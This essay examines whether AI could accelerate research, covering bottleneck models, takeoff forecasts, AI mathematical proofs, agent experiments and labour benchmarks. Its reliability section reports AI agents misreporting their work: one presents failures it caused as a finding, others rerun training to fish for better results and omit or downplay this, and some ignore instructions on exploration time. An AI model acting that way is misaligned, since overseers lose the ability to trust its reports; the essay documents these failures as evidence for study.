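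Here k is the factor by which thinking speeds up, and m is the factor by which the number of experiments falls. If thinking is infinitely fast but the project needs just as many experiments (m = 1), the project goes 2 times faster. If the researchers also choose experiments well enough to need 3.25 times fewer (m = 3.25), it goes 6.5 times faster.

This is a strong reply where most experiments fail or reveal little, since a better researcher could skip them. But it only raises the limit on the speed-up. If the five months consisted of 20 consecutive experiments, and the researchers needed at least one to confirm the result, they would still need at least a week or so, and the speed-up could not exceed 40. If the five months were a single safety trial required by law, m would stay at 1 and the speed-up at 2, because even researchers who were already sure that the drug works would have to convince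 the regulator.

The two approaches are therefore easier to combine than they appear. *Takeoff Forecast* itself accounts for scarce computing power. If researchers worked 30 times as fast with the same computers, they would have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of work. Using informal polls and their own judgement, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that progress would be only about 7 times as fast. Their estimate rises to about 25 times when they add many more copies and raise everyone to the level of the best researcher, with some allowance for the copies' lack of diversity.

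When they instead listed every way AI researchers might speed up the work and multiplied the effects, they got a 417-fold speedup, which they rejected because it felt too high. Forecasters who start from bottlenecks also have to guess how far better thinking could shrink them.

### Why Patel changed his mind and Erdil expects a longer wait

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes changing his mind about when superintelligence will arrive, a forecast that depends on this question. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

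Much of the argument draws on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without these abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method works.

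Patel also thinks that AI research, like mathematics, has many discoveries that someone could make by connecting known ideas. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told him that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before they did. Amodei makes a similar point about CRISPR. Biologists had known about this bacterial system since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Better thinking might have saved years in both cases.

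The mathematical results show that the abilities of the best people do not limit what machines can do, even outside board games. They are much less informative about bottlenecks, because mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments. AI research lies between mathematics and medicine, because its experiments give clear results, often quickly, but use expensive computers.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI could overcome that limit for long. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much more efficient with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Erdil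 thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this.

*Takeoff Forecast* describes an earlier version of the same dispute in terms of a number, r. Each time researchers double the total effort that has gone into AI software, the value of an AI's work doubles r times. If r is above 1, AI that does its own research will improve faster and faster, at least until r falls. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate was 4, which means that doubling the effort would make the AI's work 16 times as valuable. The researcher Tom Davidson had estimated 2 and later 1.2. Erdil and a colleague argued that r was probably near or below 1 after allowing for computing power and data, and that AI's efficiency would grow less than tenfold before the process slowed.

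These estimates differ partly because the forecasters measure progress in different ways. Davidson mainly looked at how much less computing power new methods need to match an old AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland want to give more weight to abilities that the old methods might not have reached with any amount of computing power. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the top chess programs. But if no amount of computing power would let the old methods match a new one, there is no obvious number for how much better the new one is, which is the same problem as with an IQ of 250.

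### Which measurements could tell the curves apart?

A useful measure needs a true zero and a unit that means the same thing at every level, as hours and computing power do. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, and 2 means programmers work twice as fast. The three authors estimate how long the amount above 1 takes to double. Uplift is easier to interpret than a test score, but it doesn't measure taste.

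Researchers could measure taste by giving people and successive AI systems the same problem and computing budget, then counting how many experiments each needs to achieve a given improvement. If every new generation of AI cut the number by the same proportion, even well beyond the best people, this would support the exponential curve. If the reductions kept shrinking while the AI systems used ever more computing power in training, this would favour a curve that levels off. The problems would have to be new to all of them, because an AI that had read about the solution would appear to have better taste than it does.

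If returns rose as steeply as the exponential curve in the invented example, a small step beyond the human range would reveal it. At +5 SD, that curve reaches 226, compared with 144 for the steady curve and 133 for the one that levels off. Telling steady gains from shrinking ones would take a larger step.

Experiments could also measure the bottlenecks directly. A company could give one team a better AI, another team more computers, and a third team both. If the better AI helped much less than the extra computers did, but helped more when combined with them, computing power would be the bottleneck.

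Patel suggests broader tests in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One is how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, which current systems do much more slowly than people. Another is whether an AI that has read only texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity. He was answering Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure that AI can't satisfy by cheating. Learning time is harder to fake than most test scores, if the games really are new. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online game shop Steam within a year, but it could do that by practising far more than a person needs to.

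All of these tests are for software, so good results would not settle how far intelligence can speed up medicine. That would require comparing how many candidate drugs people and AI systems test in patients for each one that works, and how long each trial takes.

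## Does AI have the other things that achievement needs?

Very able people need effort, judgement, colleagues, money and other people's consent to achieve much, and a shortage of any of these could hold AI back too. AI systems now do enough real work, from mathematics to paid freelance projects, for us to check whether it does. They already have some of these things, and people are giving them others, but a few depend on decisions only people can make.

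### A proof that needed little except thought

Mathematics is the simplest case, because finding a proof takes little equipment or cooperation. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how often prime numbers occur and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Few people expected a proof so soon; the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

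Claude worked on the proof with Levent Alpöge, whose account Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and found the right counterpart of that setting in the real problem. From then on, Claude supplied one surprising step after another and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took about six weeks, starting from a result that OpenAI had announced in October.

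An earlier result gives some idea of what Claude could do with less help. In August 2026, a research version of Claude improved on decades-old work on the hypothesis without proving it. TechSpot reports that about 60 copies of the model worked on the problem and about 650 ideas failed. People mostly just encouraged the model, for example by telling it to "keep going". Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of a request to prove the hypothesis.

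Claude made a real advance with encouragement and solved the whole problem with an expert's guidance. But AI and mathematics both progressed in the three months between the two results, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to Alpöge. A fairer test would give the same model the same starting point as in October and no expert.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so others could verify it without having to trust him or Claude. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran four machine checks on the proof's 175,187 files, which finished without errors the next day. Explaining the proof to people is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide for mathematicians, a 265-page working draft, still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove.

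### Persistence and working hours

AI systems clearly have the hours, since they can work all 168 hours of a week, about three times as many as the male scientific leaders in McCabe and colleagues' study did. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days with limited human guidance, a job people had expected to take years.

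It is less certain that AI has persistence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent received the main question of an unpublished paper about AI, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 left, even though their papers did not meet their own standard.

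The agents could see how much they had spent, and the researchers had encouraged them to use the rest. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring. They ran on an older Claude model than the one that tried hundreds of ideas in August, which may explain part of the contrast. Someone also kept telling the August model to continue, and this help, which takes almost no effort to give, may explain another part.

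### Judgement about what is worth doing

The same experiment is one of the best tests of judgement so far. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their ideas closely resembled those in the original papers. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets, and presented weak negative results as important findings. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

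Those reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the agents had also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail this way.

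In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI ran a test with a clearer measure of success. They asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the published technique. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that researchers use to train AI. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% once the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

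The models lacked more than good ideas. Newer models' training data probably included the human paper, but they still could not match its results. Fable 5 also could not match them when the researchers gave it the text.

Researchers had published the human technique because it worked, which made this a hard test. Many human projects with the same budget would also have found nothing, so 15% doesn't mean the model was 15% as good as a typical researcher. A fairer comparison would give the same task and budget to several people who also hadn't read the paper.

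Judgement also varies a lot between models. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models run experiments without internet access and found large differences in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results. None of them produced a fundamentally new method, but the differences suggest that better models have better research judgement, as they do other abilities.

Other evidence is more favourable. Anthropic said in June 2026 that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its work with Claude, according to The Decoder. But some decisions matter more than others. If people make 5 decisions in 100, and those 5 include which project to start, they may still determine most of what the company achieves. Anthropic described Claude as able to handle the incremental work between major changes of approach.

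Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who thinks the August result shows that AI can do interesting research, not just solve the problems people give it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, thought the result contained the new idea that the problem needed. But choosing a problem is unusually easy in mathematics, because mathematicians have kept lists of important open questions for more than a century. Often they have prepared the methods too. When an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, it used an approach that people had developed, according to Scientific American. The model therefore had help, although human mathematicians also build on one another's methods.

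### Reliability

People can't delegate much to a system if they have to find its mistakes themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI's staff, including graphic design and planning research. The two best models met 65% of the criteria that an employee's work would have to meet. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every result.

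Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it.

The models in Owen and Bye's test also misreported their work. Both repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 wrote while working that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for the model that it sometimes cheats.

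The time lost to such errors depends on how easily someone can find them. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours. An AI does it in minutes, but the person needs four hours to check the result and has to redo the task if it is wrong. If half of the results are wrong, the person spends an average of nine hours per task (4 + 0.5 × 10), so the AI saves only one hour. If a tenth are wrong, the average falls to five hours. If a computer can also do the checking, as in mathematics, the average falls to one hour.

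### Copies that work together

AI has a large advantage in numbers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that computers could soon run nearly two billion agents, though this is an upper bound that assumes cheap models. The August work on the Riemann hypothesis shows that dozens of copies of an AI can usefully work together on a difficult problem.

Copies of one system probably share its mistakes, and even models from different companies often make the same ones. Toloka, which sells testing and data to AI developers, gave several models office tasks that depended on a firm's policies. When two models from different developers failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Comparing their answers would not have revealed that error. Toloka has a commercial interest in finding such faults, but the result is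 plausible because developers train their models on much of the same text. Using different models or automatic checks can reduce the problem, but adding more copies would do little.

### Social skill, trust and legal standing

Much of the social skill that a job requires is working out what other people need. Hong and colleagues showed Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. Its graphic contained too much information to communicate anything well, whereas a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the reviewers gave the agents' papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. These are failures to communicate, and better models could overcome them. They are weak evidence about whether AI could win allies or persuade a hostile committee.

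Trust is different because other people have to grant it. In mathematics, machine checking can take its place. Anthropic notes that experts can take months or years to understand a new result well enough to be confident it is right, and Lean can remove most of that delay. Yet after the August result, Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined them. Nobody can check a business plan or a school reform line by line, so people rely on a record of good work, which takes time to build, or on having someone to blame if things go wrong.

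Blame requires legal standing, and an AI system generally can't own property, sign a contract in its own name or pay compensation. A person or company has to do these things on its behalf. Greater intelligence wouldn't directly change this, although legislators could. A company may be willing to sign whatever its AI recommends, which would give the AI great influence, but the company would own the results and could withdraw its consent.

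### Money and accounts

People have begun to give AI access to their money. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, a rival agent, in a month and a half, according to the news outlet CNA. Convenience alone seems enough to persuade many people to hand over some control.

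The agents are also getting better at using what they receive. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes.

This access is limited because the money belongs to the user, who can disconnect the account. An agent that buys someone's groceries isn't building up capital of its own. The agents that left more than half of their research budget unspent also show that money is of little use without judgement.

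### Physical experiments

AI depends on people most when the work involves physical things. An agent with a bank card can order chemicals or pay a laboratory, but someone has to do the work.

People could give AI control of automated laboratories, but it would still have to wait for results, as the previous section described. Even experiments that run entirely on computers depend on someone choosing to provide the machines. Owen and Bye's models, for example, could use at most 3,000 processor-hours.

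### Freelance projects and finished software

Clients care whether the work they pay for is good enough, not which abilities went into it. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can produce such work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. Human judges compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent's score is the share of projects in which they judge its work to be at least as good.

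The table combines results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* with newer results from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | AI system | Projects done at least as well as by a professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
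| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but a much smaller improvement at each step of a project could produce a rise that large. Suppose each project has ten steps, all of which must go right, and an agent is equally likely to succeed at each. An agent that succeeds at each step 69% of the time will complete about 2.5% of its projects, and one that succeeds just under 92% of the time will complete 41%. As in Shockley's model of scientific productivity, moderate improvements at every step multiply into a large one. To complete 90% of its projects, an agent would have to succeed at 99% of steps.

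For its newer results, the Center for AI Safety also used better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and organise its work), so only part of the gain came from the models themselves. Even the best agent still fell short of the professional in nearly six projects out of ten.

In software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes the study.

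A bottleneck outside coding could produce such a gap. Suppose writing code took 36% of the time needed for a release, and planning, testing and review took the rest. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, releases would rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. Programmers may also have put more into each release, or written code that was not worth releasing. The totals do not show which of these happened.

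The slow growth in downloads is harder to blame on programmers. People have limited time to try new software, and better programs mostly compete with one another for that time. An AI that took over planning and review could increase releases much further without giving anyone more time to try them.

### Lasting needs or ordinary shortfalls?

This evidence may mean that achievement depends on things that intelligence can't replace. Judgement may come from years of dealing with the consequences of one's decisions, and consent, money and time come from outside the mind. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, which is consistent with this interpretation. The evidence could instead mean that AI systems are not yet good enough at planning, checking and communicating, and that these shortfalls will close as earlier ones did.

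| | If the complements are lasting | If the gaps are shortfalls in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects | Scores level off well short of 100% | Scores keep rising with each generation |
| Open-ended research | People still have to choose projects and judge results | AI matches new human methods it has never seen |
| Software | Releases and downloads keep lagging behind code | Releases catch up as AI takes over planning and review |
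| Companies | Firms led by people with AI advisers hold their own | Firms led by AI pull ahead once the law and investors allow them |

So far, the gaps in what AI can do on a computer look more like shortfalls than fixed limits. Scores on freelance work have risen so fast that no limit is visible yet. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Hong and colleagues had to drop a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities AI research needs are also becoming harder to measure.

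AI has improved more at some kinds of work than at others. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the Epoch test with six models in November, and none met the standard for an employee. A pass mark can hide progress, since a model that goes from meeting 65% of the criteria to meeting 95% still fails. But the models did worst on open-ended tasks, which are hard for developers to train for because success is hard to define.

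Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including the improvement of AI. Williams thinks this may be right, but also that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The failures described above do not settle the question, because most occurred where nobody had a quick and certain test of success. If agents began to pass evaluations like Kirgis and colleagues' without special training for them, that limit would become much less likely.

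The first reading is stronger for consent, legal standing and the pace of physical experiments. An AI might persuade people to grant it more authority or find ways to need fewer experiments, but it can't give itself legal rights or make a patient recover just by thinking harder. Still, the spread of personal agents shows that people may provide some of these complements quickly.

Today's systems are also an imperfect test of what an intelligence far above ours could do, because their abilities are so uneven. Claude helped to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years, while a related model could not design a clear chart from examples. Such extreme contrasts are rare among people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A system with judgement as exceptional as Claude's mathematics might avoid most of the failures described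 here. Nobody has built one, so we have not been able to test whether it would still need people's money, trust and permission.
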